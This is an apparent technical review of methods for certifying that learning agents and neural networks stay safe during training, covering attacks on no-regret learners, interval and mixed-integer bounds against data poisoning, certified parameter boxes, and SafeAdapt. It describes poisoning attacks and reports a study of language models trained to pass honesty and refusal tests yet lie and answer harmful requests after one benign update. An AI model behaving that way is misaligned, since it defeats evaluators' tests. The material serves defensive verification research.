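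*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, October 2026) extended this to every deterministic mean-based learner that abandons inferior actions quickly enough. A learner is deterministic here if the history fixes its action probabilities. Letting the optimiser randomise its own actions does not make its problem easier.

Their proof uses independent sets, which are sets of nodes in a graph with no two nodes joined by an edge. The learner has an action for each node and an "alarm" action for each edge, among others. Harm occurs when the attacker "harvests" a node while the learner plays that node's action. With the scale of the construction set to 100, an attack goes like this:

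1. The attacker plays a set-up action until every node's action has a total payoff of −100.
2. It activates one node 150 times, which raises that total to 50 and makes the node's action the learner's favourite.
3. It harvests the node 50 times. Each harvest does harm and lowers the total by 1, so the total ends at 0.
4. It moves on to another node. If the two nodes share an edge, activating the new one raises the edge's alarm to 150. The learner then prefers the alarm, and harvesting does almost no harm.

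The attacker can therefore do about 50 units of harm for each node in an independent set, so finding the worst attack requires finding a large independent set. For some constant r, it is NP-hard to distinguish graphs whose largest independent set contains 1/r of the nodes from graphs where it contains at most 1/(128r). By Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's bounds, the worst total harm is at least about T/(6r) in the first case and at most about 3T/(64r) in the second. Estimating the worst total harm accurately enough to tell these cases apart is therefore also NP-hard, even if the verifier doesn't need to find the attack.

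The attacker faces the same computational difficulty, so the true worst case may be an attack that nobody could compute. That is only weakly reassuring, because a much cruder attack may still do unacceptable harm. The hard games are also artificial, with exact payoffs and a number of actions that grows with T. Assos and colleagues cite efficient algorithms for a multiplicative-weights learner when both sides have two actions, and for learners with a small, bounded memory.

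The hardness results above need only P ≠ NP or, for the EXPTIME-complete problems, no assumption at all.

The problem is easy in zero-sum games, where the attacker's gain is the learner's loss. Every such game has a value, which is the average payoff per round that the attacker can secure against any opponent. Linear programming computes this value efficiently. An attacker that plays its best response to the learner's current probabilities gets at least the value in every round. Over T rounds, no attack can get more than T times the value plus the learner's regret, which is how far the learner's total payoff falls short of what its best single action would have earned.

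A well-tuned multiplicative-weights learner with ten actions and payoffs between −1 and 1 has a regret of at most about 2,150 over a million rounds, so the worst average harm is within 0.0022 of the game's value. This bound is useful only if the learner's training loss includes all the harm that the specification forbids. Because the bound limits only average harm, a single catastrophic round could still occur.

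### Merging states that behave alike

Treating several states as one also shrinks the system. Parameters that give the same current policy may still need to be kept separate, because they can lead to different policies after the next update, as they did for the two-action learner.

A bisimulation is a grouping that avoids this error. Any two states in the same group must be either both bad or both not bad, and for every choice the data source can make, they must have the same probability of moving to each group. The grouped system then has the same worst-case failure probability as the original. To find the coarsest such grouping, a program starts with two groups, bad and not bad. It splits any group whose states have different probabilities of moving to the current groups under the same choice, and repeats until no group needs splitting.

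For the two-action learner with exact arithmetic, bisimulation merges no states if the source can send any data and b is the unsafe action. Suppose a's value is 1/2 in one copy of the learner and 17/32 in a second, and b's value is 0 in both. The rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 for b bring its value to 33/64, which lies between the two values of a. The first copy now prefers b, while the second still prefers a. The same method separates any two different pairs of values, because enough updates can place one action's value in any gap.

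Bisimulation reduces the state space when the learner stores details that never affect its later behavior. If a learner keeps a log of n rewards, each 0 or 1, but uses only their number and sum, the 2ⁿ possible logs merge into n + 1 groups. For 20 rewards, that reduces 1,048,576 states to 21.

Symmetry also reduces the number of states to check. Swapping two hidden units of a network, along with their weights and optimiser state, changes neither the policy nor the effect of ordinary gradient training. *State-Space Abstractions for Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes how model checkers keep one representative of each set of symmetric states, provided the symmetry preserves the property being checked. For the network with 32 hidden units, this merges up to 32! settings into one. But 32! is only about 2¹¹⁸, so about 2,986 of the original 3,104 bits remain.

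*SMCL* (2016), a model checker for learning in games, builds its states from the learner's estimates and current strategy, and applies the update rule to find new ones. It keeps the model small by merging states that it classes as similar in behaviour. A proof about the merged model holds for the learner only if similar states remain similar after every update, or if the verifier accounts for their differences.

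### Learning rules that forget

For some learning rules, it is possible to bound that difference. Suppose the parameters never leave a region of diameter D, and every update with the same data item d shrinks distances by at least a factor c below 1:

‖U(θ, d) − U(θ̃, d)‖ ≤ c · ‖θ − θ̃‖

Two copies of the learner that start anywhere in the region and receive the same k items end up at most cᵏ · D apart, where D is the region's diameter. The last k items therefore almost determine the parameters, regardless of the starting point or any earlier items. With c = 1/2 and k = 10, the copies end up at most 1/1,024 of the diameter apart.

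This allows a verifier to replace the parameters with a list of recent data. Each state of the new model consists of the environment's state and the last k data items. To find the possible actions, the verifier runs the learning rule on those items from a fixed reference point, which gives an estimate θ̂. The model then allows every action that any parameters within cᵏ · D of θ̂ could produce. After each step, the newest item joins the list and the oldest drops out.

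Every real run has a matching run in this model, so if the model cannot reach a bad state, neither can the learner. With q kinds of data, the model has at most |S| · qᵏ states once k items have arrived, plus a smaller number for the start-up period, regardless of the number of parameters.

If the specification limits a probability, the policy needs a safety margin. For example, one version of the delivery robot updates θ, its probability of moving fast, after every trip. A fast arrival moves θ halfway towards 0.4, and any other result moves it halfway towards 0. On every second trip, the robot carries glass and always moves slowly. The robot starts at θ = 0.25, and its crash risk is acceptable if θ is at most 1/3.

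Here c = 1/2, and θ always lies between 0 and 0.4. If the reference point is 0.2, the true θ is never more than 0.2 away at the start, so the error after k trips is at most 0.2/2ᵏ:

| Recent trips, oldest first | Estimate of θ | Largest possible θ |
|---|---|---|
| Fast arrival | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Other, fast arrival | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Fast arrival, other | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Other, other | 0.05 | 0.10 |

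With only one remembered trip, the result is inconclusive because 0.40 is above the limit. With two remembered trips, every case is safe. The glass prevents two fast arrivals in a row, and during start-up θ is at most 0.325, which is also below the limit. The range from 0 to 0.4 would not have proved this, because it ignores the order of the trips.

The two-action learner does not quite meet the condition, because updating a's value does not shrink a difference in b's value. The verifier can instead store the last ten rewards for each action. This gives about a million combinations and determines each value to within 1/1,024. The greedy choice is certain whenever the two estimates differ by more than 2/1,024.

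Gradient descent is contractive if the steps are small enough and the loss is smooth and curves upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each update, supplies that curvature when the rest of the loss is smooth and convex. But weight decay isn't enough on its own. Chatziafratis and colleagues showed that their construction still works when weight decay multiplies the weights by any factor between about 0.71 and 1 at each step.

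This is because their loss has a kink, where the update changes abruptly. Without weight decay, the data point x = −2, y = 1 leaves a weight of −0.51 unchanged but moves a weight of −0.49 to −2.49, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 1.98.

Even for contractive rules, the model is small only if the learner forgets quickly. With two kinds of data, an error of at most 0.1 per cent of the diameter requires:

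| c | Items to remember | Possible lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.8 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 0.9 | 66 | about 7 × 10¹⁹ |
| 0.99 | 688 | about 10²⁰⁷ |

A learning rate of 0.1 with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.01 gives c = 0.999 if the rest of the loss adds no curvature, and the verifier would have to keep a list of 6,905 items. If the learner uses a replay buffer, it can train on an old item again until something overwrites it, so the list has to be at least as long as the buffer. And if the data are camera images, the number of possible items is enormous. For such learners, a verifier has to enclose the parameters in a simple set, such as a box or a polytope, instead of listing the data that could have produced them.

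## Computing an outer bound on the parameters training can reach

Abstract interpretation runs a program on a whole set of values instead of a single one. Bacci and colleagues used it to compute a set that contains every state a moving object can reach. Applying it to a learning rule gives a set that contains all the parameters training can reach.

Let D be the set of data items that the source may supply at any one update. The verifier starts from a set Θ₀ that contains the initial parameters, and at each step computes a new set that satisfies

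Θₜ₊₁ ⊇ {U(θ, d) : θ ∈ Θₜ, d ∈ D}

By induction, Θₜ contains all the parameters that the learner can reach in t updates, whichever items arrive and in whatever order. The verifier then checks all the policies in the set at once. Checking the last set is enough if the learner acts only after training, but if it acts while it learns, the verifier has to check every set.

For the delivery robot that adds 0.05 to θ after each fast arrival, the interval after one trip is [0.25, 0.30], which is below the limit of 1/3. After two trips it is [0.25, 0.35], which extends past the limit, so the proof covers the first two trips but not the third. The interval also contains values the robot never reaches, such as 0.27. These extra values don't affect the result here, but for neural networks they often determine whether the method can prove anything.

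### Abstract Gradient Training

The main methods come from work on data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) introduced Abstract Gradient Training, which encloses the parameters in a box, with one interval per parameter. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) combined poisoning, data deletion and privacy in one framework and added methods that give tighter bounds.

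Suppose the attacker can change up to n examples in each batch, each by a limited amount. The first box contains only the initial parameters. Each update then takes four steps:

1. **Forward pass.** For every example, compute intervals for the output of each layer. They must hold for all parameters in the box and all permitted versions of the example.
2. **Backward pass.** From these intervals, compute bounds on the gradient of the loss with respect to each parameter.
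3. **Aggregation.** Combine the bounds for single examples into a lower bound g_L and an upper bound g_U on the average gradient of the batch.
4. **Update.** With learning rate α, the new lower limit is θ_L − α·g_U and the new upper limit is θ_U − α·g_L.

The aggregation step uses the limit on how many examples an attacker can change. Suppose a batch has four examples. For one parameter, the upper bounds on their gradients are 1, 2, 0 and 1 if the examples are unchanged, and 2, 5, 1 and 1.5 if the attacker changes them. An attacker who can change only one example raises the average most by changing the second, so g_U = (1 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 1.75. Without the limit, g_U would be about 2.4. The program chooses which examples to change separately for each parameter. This is sound but pessimistic, because a real attacker has to change the same example for all of them.

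If the attacker can replace an example with anything, the replacement's gradient can be arbitrarily large, so the learner must clip each component of every example's gradient to between −κ and κ. In each component, n replacements then contribute at most nκ to the sum. The guarantee holds only for training with clipping. All the bounds also assume fixed initial parameters, a fixed order of examples and fixed settings such as the learning rate.

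Interval operations take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones, and Sosnin and colleagues found that the whole procedure usually took less than twice as long as normal training. To check a prediction, the program runs the network on the input with the final box in place of the weights. If the lowest possible score of one class is above the highest possible score of every other, all networks in the box choose that class. The same test works for a policy that picks the action with the highest score, but it checks only one step at a time.

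### Why the boxes keep growing

A learner with a single parameter shows the main weakness of interval arithmetic. At each update, it moves θ a tenth of the way towards a target y:

θ′ = θ − 0.1(θ − y)

This is gradient descent on the loss (θ − y)²/2 with a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose the learner starts from a known value, and y is uncertain by ±ε. Collecting the terms gives θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1y, so an interval of width w becomes one of width 0.9w + 0.2ε. After t updates the true width is

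2ε(1 − 0.9ᵗ)

which never exceeds 2ε.

Interval arithmetic works through the original formula from the inside out. Subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so θ − y has width w + 2ε. Subtracting a tenth of that from θ adds widths again, and the result is 1.1w + 0.2ε. After t updates this gives

2ε(1.1ᵗ − 1)

| Updates | True width | Width from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2ε | 0.2ε |
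| 10 | 1.30ε | 3.19ε |
| 50 | 1.99ε | 233ε |
| 100 | 2.00ε | about 27,600ε |

This is the dependency problem. The formula contains θ twice, and interval arithmetic lets the two occurrences vary independently, so an update that brings parameters closer together appears to spread them out. Rewriting the formula as 0.9θ + 0.1y avoids the problem because each variable occurs only once, but a network's gradient is usually too complicated to rewrite this way.

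In *FullCert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) analysed the problem for a similar interval method that also covers tampering with the input at test time. They showed that the parameter intervals can never shrink, because every update widens them by the learning rate times the width of the gradient's interval. In the convex case, they found that the method starts to diverge once the box contains a possible optimum. For the learner above, that happens when the intervals for θ and y overlap. The difference θ − y can then be positive or negative, so each update raises θ's upper limit and lowers its lower limit.

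Lorenz and colleagues concluded that fewer updates and smaller steps should both help. In their experiments, however, a learning rate of 1.0 gave slightly better results than 0.01, probably because training needed fewer updates.

### Tighter bounds and what they cost

A zonotope avoids much of this growth by recording where each uncertainty comes from. It expresses every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared error symbols, each between −1 and 1. In the example, y = y₀ + εe. After one update the uncertain part of θ is 0.1εe, and after two it is

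0.1εe − 0.1(0.1εe − εe) = 0.19εe

The terms in e combine, and the width is 0.38ε, which is exact. Interval arithmetic gives 0.42ε.

In *Learning from Uncertain Data*, Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024) used zonotopes to train linear regression models on data with errors and gaps. The gradients multiply uncertain quantities together, so the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of updates. Replacing some terms with new symbols limits the number of terms but breaks the links between quantities, and in one of their examples the zonotope then kept growing. They therefore designed a replacement rule for which they could calculate a fixed point directly.

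The fixed point encloses the model that training converges to for every possible version of the dataset, however many updates that takes. But it may not enclose the parameters that training passes through before converging, and the method works only for linear regression with a penalty on large weights. In tests with uncertain labels, Zhu and colleagues certified every prediction at error levels where an earlier interval method failed on most.

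A polytope can bound weighted sums of parameters as well as individual parameters. For example, it can limit the sum of two weights to at most 1. Computing each such bound requires solving an optimisation problem.

Mixed-integer programs are the most precise option. They describe training with equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Variables restricted to 0 or 1 represent which examples the attacker changes and which units of the network are active. Products of uncertain weights and activations make some of the constraints quadratic. A solver finds the lowest and highest possible value of each parameter, which is NP-hard in general. Linear programs are faster to solve but give looser bounds, because they let the 0-or-1 variables take fractional values and replace the products with linear bounds.

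Sosnin and colleagues compared several of these methods on the half-moons dataset, which consists of two interleaving crescents of points. They trained a classifier with 10 parameters for 14 updates on 128 examples, and the attacker could flip one label. In each case they computed a box around the final parameters:

| Method | Total width of the box | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 | 2.2 seconds |
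| Linear program, whole run | 207.7 | 157 seconds |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program, one update at a time | 198.5 | 290 seconds |
| Mixed-integer linear program, whole run | 16.6 | 2.5 hours |
| Mixed-integer quadratic program, whole run | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

The two quadratic programs describe each update equally precisely. But solving one update at a time means drawing a new box after each, which makes the result 13 times as wide. Most of the looseness in this test therefore comes from discarding how the parameters depend on each other and on the flipped label. There were few enough possible flips that the experimenters could also retrain the model for every one, which confirmed that each limit of the last box is attainable.

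Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024), in *MIBP-Cert*, also solve each update exactly and then draw a box. Their program treats both occurrences of θ as the same number, so intervals can shrink, and for the one-parameter learner this would give the true width. They compared the method with its two predecessors on a half-moons task. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test points for which the method proves that every network in the final set gives the right answer:

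| Largest change to each input feature | Abstract Gradient Training | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| 0.001 | 82.3 | 82.2 | 82.0 |
| 0.01 | 69.0 | 71.5 | 81.4 |

The extra precision helps only with the largest change, and it can take a lot of computation. Over the first two updates, the solver explored 4 branches for batches of 10 examples and changes of 0.01, but 174,552 for batches of 100 and changes of 0.1.

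In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) encode all of training and the final test in one problem. Their method is sound and complete, but they tested it only on models with a single linear layer and at most 320 training examples. On a half-moons task with 100 examples, the solver could identify the worst attack within an hour only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. For larger attacks, it still gave a valid bound. Earlier methods had a certified accuracy of 0 in all these tests, partly because a single bad example has more influence in a small dataset.

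### Results for larger networks

The experiments with larger networks use intervals. Lorenz and colleagues used FullCert to train networks to distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, using 9,831 images. When the attacker could change every pixel by at most 0.0001, networks trained from scratch had a certified accuracy of about 60 per cent, while guessing would give roughly 50 per cent. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. Certified accuracy was higher for networks that had first trained on 100 clean images, because they started closer to the optimum.

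Larger networks are sometimes easier to certify. On the half-moons task with changes of 0.01, certified accuracy rose from 71.5 per cent with 10 units per layer to 79 per cent with 30, then fell to 63 per cent with 40. FullCert's software does not round its bounds outwards, so a rounding error could in principle invalidate a certificate, though Lorenz and colleagues consider the effect negligible.

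The bounds are more useful when the attacker can reach only part of the data and most of the network stays fixed. Sosnin and colleagues trained a network on retinal scans without the rarest disease class, then trained only its dense layers on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from the missing class. With fewer than about 600 wrong labels per batch, the certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before this second round, so the new data was guaranteed to improve accuracy however the wrong labels were chosen.

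The experiment closest to an agent's policy used PilotNet, a network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. Sosnin and colleagues pre-trained it on five driving videos, then trained its dense layers on a sixth with difficult lighting, allowing for an attacker who could alter some of the recorded angles. Training reduced the error on the new video. The certified limit on the error rose with the number of altered angles, and how fast it rose depended strongly on the size of each alteration.

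Developers can get stronger guarantees by changing the learner. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the data among many networks and combines their votes, so one bad example can affect only one vote. Sosnin and colleagues compared this method with Abstract Gradient Training on handwritten digits, and Deep Partition Aggregation did better at every attack size. But it used 3,000 networks and took about 20 hours, while Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

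The largest models so far are language models with a trainable classifier on top. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) used Abstract Gradient Training to bound how much the classifier can change when training examples are replaced. From this bound it derived limits on the expected gap between the classifier's performance on training data and on new data. These limits were orders of magnitude tighter than those from other sound methods, but they cover only the training of the classifier, not of the language model underneath.

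### When the data depend on the policy

In all these experiments, the dataset exists before training, and only part of it is uncertain. In reinforcement learning, the parameters determine the actions, which determine the data that arrive next. A different action early on can lead to entirely different states, so there may be no fixed dataset that the real data stay close to.

One sound solution is to let D contain every record the environment could produce after any action, so that it doesn't matter how the policy influences the data. For a similar reason, the exact certificates of Sosnin and colleagues also cover attackers who watch the parameters and adapt during training. But such a large D usually makes the bounds useless.

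The greedy two-action learner shows the difference. Its values start at 1 for the safe action a and 0 for the unsafe action b, and each update moves a value halfway towards the reward. If D contains records of both actions, then after two updates the box contains every value from 1/4 to 1 for a and from 0 to 3/4 for b. Some parameters in the box make b the greedy choice, so the proof fails.

A joint analysis first computes which actions the policies in the box can take. At the start the only possible action is a, so the learner can receive only records of a. The earlier invariant for this learner shows that this remains true after every update, so with exact arithmetic the proof succeeds for any number of updates.

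In general, the verifier has to enclose environment states and parameters together. At each step it must find all the actions that the enclosed policies can take, all the states and rewards that can follow, and all the updates that these can cause. None of the methods above does this. A box that is too wide also gets wider as the analysis continues, because it allows actions the learner would never take, and these produce data it would never see, which widen the box further.

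Standard agents cause two more problems. Q-learning calculates its targets from its own estimates, so the parameters appear in even more places in the update. Exploration and random sampling from a replay buffer also break the assumption that the examples come in a fixed order. The verifier would have to cover every order, or its bound would hold for only one random seed.

For neural networks, the methods currently give bounds for a fixed number of updates and limited changes to a known dataset. A guarantee for unlimited training needs an invariant, which is a set of parameters that no update can leave. For the one-parameter learner, the interval within ε of y₀ is invariant because if θ and y are both in it, then 0.9θ + 0.1y is too. Interval arithmetic on the original formula can never confirm this, because it turns an interval of width w into one of width 1.1w + 0.2ε. Developers can avoid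 searching for an invariant by choosing a region in advance and projecting the parameters back into it whenever an update takes them outside.

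## Keeping updates inside a certified region of parameters

Projection moves the parameters to the nearest point of the chosen region whenever an update takes them outside it, so the region is invariant by design. If a developer first proves that every policy in the region is safe, the proof still applies after any number of updates, regardless of the data or optimiser.

For the delivery robot, the region is the interval from 0 to 1/3, where the crash risk is within the limit of 5 per cent. After a fast arrival, the projected rule is

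θ′ = min(θ + 0.05, 1/3)

θ rises from 0.25 to 0.30 and then to 1/3, where it stays. Even an attacker who feeds the robot false reports of fast arrivals cannot push θ any higher. But the proof depends on the model of the hall. If a leak keeps the floor wet on every trip, a fast step crashes with probability 0.4, and at θ = 1/3 the robot crashes on 20 per cent of trips.

Tests of the current policy cannot prove that nearby policies are safe. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained language models that passed standard tests of honesty, privacy and refusal of harmful requests. After a single gradient step on harmless data, the models lied, revealed data that earlier training had removed, and answered harmful requests.

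### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call a certified region a locally invariant domain. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a model with parameters θ does on an input x whose correct answer is y. A locally invariant domain is a connected set T that contains the current parameters and satisfies

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T

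where E is the average over the data of the old task. If φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and δ = 0.1, then every model in T is right at least 90 per cent of the time on that task.

If the current model meets the specification, the set containing only its parameters is a valid domain, but it allows no learning. Enlarging a domain can only improve the best result available on a new task, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for the largest one. Because an exact search over all shapes is intractable, they restrict the search to simple shapes such as boxes or zonotopes, and they use boxes in their experiments. Projecting onto a box only requires clipping each weight to its limits.

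To check a box, the program runs each example through the network with intervals in place of weights, as Abstract Gradient Training does after training, and calculates a worst-case loss. Unlike Abstract Gradient Training, it does not have to track the training, so it needs no bounds on gradients, and looseness in the bounds does not carry over from one update to the next.

A network with two weights shows what the search does. For an input x, its output is w₂ · max(0, w₁x). The weights start at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1, and the specification requires an output of at least 1 when x = 1. If w₁ may change by up to a and w₂ by up to b, the lowest output in the box is (2 − a)(1 − b). The box with the largest area that keeps this at 1 or more lets both weights change by about 29 per cent:

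| Weight | Start | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 2 | 1.41 | 2.59 |
| w₂ | 1 | 0.71 | 1.29 |

This box leaves out w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 0.5, although those weights compute exactly the same function as the original ones.

Real networks have too many weights to solve this by hand, so the program combines the size of the box and the specification into one formula:

L = size of the box + λ · (δ − worst-case loss over the box)

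The program alternates between changing the limits of the box to increase L and adjusting λ. It raises λ if the worst-case loss is above δ and lowers it if the loss is below δ, but never lets λ become negative. A high λ makes the box shrink until it meets the specification again. This primal-dual method needs smooth functions, so the program uses the probability that the network gives to the right answer instead of plain accuracy. The search may stop at a box that slightly violates the specification, so the program then checks the real accuracy over the finished box. Only this last check counts as a certificate.

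A smaller box can be more useful than the largest one. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 steps, but the boxes that allowed the best results on the next task had appeared early. The search tended to widen the limits for weights that hardly affected the output and to freeze weights that the next task needed. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore save boxes during the search. In later training, they project the parameters onto whichever saved box is closest or gives the lowest loss on the current batch. This is sound because every saved box has its own certificate.

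A certificate computed from examples covers only those examples, while the definition refers to an average over all the data of the old task. Hoeffding's inequality closes the gap. For a loss between 0 and 1 and N independent examples, the average over the examples must be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

for the specification to hold with confidence 1 − β. To certify an error of at most 10 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the worst-case error over the box must be at most 6.1 per cent on 1,000 examples, or 8.8 per cent on 10,000. The examples for this check should be separate from those that shaped the box, because a box fitted to particular examples will look better on them than on new ones. One check then covers every model in the box, since the interval calculation gives a single worst-case loss per example.

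### Learning one task after another

If a model learns several tasks in turn, each old task has its own box, and the parameters must stay inside all of them. The intersection of boxes is easy to compute. If one task allows a weight between 0.2 and 0.8 and another between 0.5 and 1.1, the weight must stay between 0.5 and 0.8. The intersection is never empty, because it always contains the parameters at which the newest box was computed, but it can only shrink as tasks are added.

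*Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022) introduced this use of nested boxes with an algorithm called InterContiNet. The algorithm uses boxes because finding the intersection of regions with arbitrary shapes is NP-hard. For each task, InterContiNet trains the centre of the box in the usual way, within the limits of the previous box. It then makes the new box as large as fits inside the old one and shrinks it until the worst-case accuracy reaches a chosen share of the normal accuracy. In one run, the network classified 95.3 per cent of the first task's training images correctly. With a share of 95 per cent, its accuracy on those images could not fall below about 90.5 per cent, whatever it learned later.

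In one set of experiments, a network learned handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each, without access to earlier data. The table gives the average accuracy over all five tasks at the end, in per cent. In the first column, every task uses the same two classes, while in the second the network has to tell all ten digits apart:

| Training method | Two shared classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
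| No protection | 64.6 | 19.0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.9 | 18.9 |
| Learning without forgetting | 82.8 | 49.4 |
| InterContiNet | 77.8 | 40.7 |
| All data at once | 99.0 | 98.5 |

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the network's outputs. Unlike these two methods, InterContiNet gives a guarantee. Its accuracy is between theirs in the first column and well above elastic weight consolidation's in the second. All of these methods are far less accurate than a network trained on all the data at once.

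InterContiNet cannot handle batch normalisation, a common component that rescales signals using running averages of recent data. Those averages affect the network's output, so a box that covers only the weights does not cover the whole policy. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest freezing the averages after the first task. They also warn that a long series of tasks, or a maliciously designed dataset, could shrink the box to nothing. The network could then no longer learn, although the old tasks would still be safe.

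According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, InterContiNet's search is also numerically unstable. Its learning rate for the widths of the box had to range from 1,000 down to 10⁻²⁰. On two digit tasks, their own search for a box took about 13 seconds and InterContiNet's took 52. Including training, the totals were 43 and 70 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

Their main difficulty was making the box useful for the next task. In the ten-class setting, a network confined to an ordinary box reached only 0.20 accuracy on its second task. They used a few examples of that task to estimate which weights it would need, fixed the other 82.5 per cent, and searched for a box that let the rest vary more. Accuracy rose to 0.73. Without examples of the next task, the best choice of weights to fix gave 0.39. The examples affect only which box the search finds, so the guarantee for the first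 task is just as strong. But a developer who cannot predict what the model will have to learn loses most of this benefit.

Other tests used classifiers on top of five frozen language models, some commercial and some open. Each classifier first learned to detect hate speech in one dataset, then trained on five others while the parameters of a single linear layer stayed inside a box that guaranteed a minimum accuracy on the first. Accuracy on the new datasets was sometimes slightly lower than without the box and sometimes equal. The guaranteed minimum was conservative but high enough to be useful.

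### SafeAdapt: a safe action in every dangerous state

Different policies visit different states, so an average over a fixed dataset is not enough to certify an agent. A policy could choose correctly in 99 per cent of the states in a dataset and then spend its time in the remaining 1 per cent. Anisimov and colleagues therefore require a safe choice in every state where an unsafe one is possible. Their method, SafeAdapt, has three stages.

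First, an engineer writes a function that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The function can be a simple rule, such as "next to a hole, moving towards it is unsafe", and doesn't need exact transition probabilities. A program applies the function to every state and lists the critical states, which are those with at least one unsafe action, and the safe actions in each.

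Next, SafeAdapt computes a box of weights around the current policy. The deployed agent is greedy, so the proof has to show that its most probable action is safe. Whether it is safe can change abruptly as the weights change, which makes it hard to optimise directly. SafeAdapt instead uses the total probability of the safe actions. Suppose a state has M safe actions and their total probability is above

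M / (1 + M)

Suppose the M safe actions have a total probability above M/(1 + M). Their average probability is then above 1/(1 + M), so at least one of them is that high. The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the greedy choice. With three safe actions, for example, the threshold for the total is 0.75.

The test is sound but incomplete. If the only safe action has probability 0.25 and four unsafe ones have 0.1875 each, the greedy choice is safe, but the test fails because the total probability of safe actions, 0.25, is below the threshold of 0.5. SafeAdapt reduces this problem by sharpening the probabilities, which pushes them towards 0 and 1 without changing which action is most probable. It then uses the primal-dual method to find a large box in which the lower bound on the total stays above the threshold in every critical state. It sets M to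 the largest number of safe actions in any critical state.

In the last stage, the agent learns a new task with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. After every gradient step, SafeAdapt clips each weight to its limits.

Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a grid on which an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The new task had its holes in different places. Before computing the box, they gave the first policy extra training on the critical states, because an agent that rarely visits a state may never learn a safe action there. These are the averages over 10 random seeds on a 4 × 4 grid:

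| Policy | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe runs, old task | Reward, old task | Reward, new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| SafeAdapt | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

With elastic weight consolidation, agents chose safe actions in 94 per cent of critical states, but in four of the ten seeds the agent fell into a hole, because one unsafe choice on its usual route is enough to cause a fall. A strong enough reward can also outweigh the method's penalty on changing parameters, whereas clipping keeps the parameters within a hard limit.

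In the second environment, Poisoned Apple, the agent collects good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and has to avoid poisoned ones. SafeAdapt again kept a safe choice in every critical state of the old task, while the other two methods did so in 93 per cent of them. Yet every run was safe under all three methods, presumably because the agents did not reach the states with unsafe choices from the usual start. Those choices would matter if the agent started somewhere else. On the new task, SafeAdapt earned 0.96, the same as unconstrained PPO, while elastic weight consolidation earned 0.86. But on the old task, SafeAdapt's reward fell from 1.96 to 0.91, as the agent still avoided the poison but collected apples less well.

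The box became more restrictive on larger grids. On an 8 × 8 Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old task but solved the new one only 88 per cent of the time. Unconstrained PPO always solved the new task, but it chose a safe action in only 49 per cent of the old task's critical states and had no safe runs on that task.

### Why this condition survives a change of policy

If every policy in the box chooses a safe action in every critical state, the agent stays safe however often the learning rule changes the weights within the box, even in the middle of a run. Suppose the agent is in a safe state and follows any policy from the box. If the state is critical, the policy chooses a safe action, and if it is not, every action is safe. The next state is therefore safe, and the same argument applies there to whichever policy from the box the learner has by then, so the whole run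 is safe.

The corridor robot would fail this test. It fell into the pit by alternating between two policies that were each safe when run alone from the start. The test includes position 3, where policy A steps into the pit, even though A never goes there by itself.

The argument requires every critical state to have at least one safe action, which is not always true when labels are based only on the next step. A car one metre from a wall at 50 kilometres per hour has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash. The remedy is to label such states unsafe too, relabel the actions that might lead to them, and repeat until nothing changes. If the starting state is still safe at the end, the agent can always find a safe action. This calculation requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield, which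 would allow specifications that cover more steps.

### Where the guarantee stops

SafeAdapt's proof covers greedy choices, but PPO picks actions at random while it trains. For a critical state, the proof keeps the total probability of unsafe actions below 1/(1 + M), or 25 per cent at each step when M = 3, and this bound applies only to the sharpened probabilities. An agent that explored on the old task could therefore still fall into a hole, so a learner that explores after deployment needs further protection.

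The guarantee also covers only the old task. In Frozen Lake, the agent's observation includes a label that identifies the task, and the critical states all carry the old label. The agent can therefore still fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. If the engineer can already describe the dangers of the new task, a program can add the new task's critical states to the list before computing the box, as long as a single policy can be safe in every state on the list.

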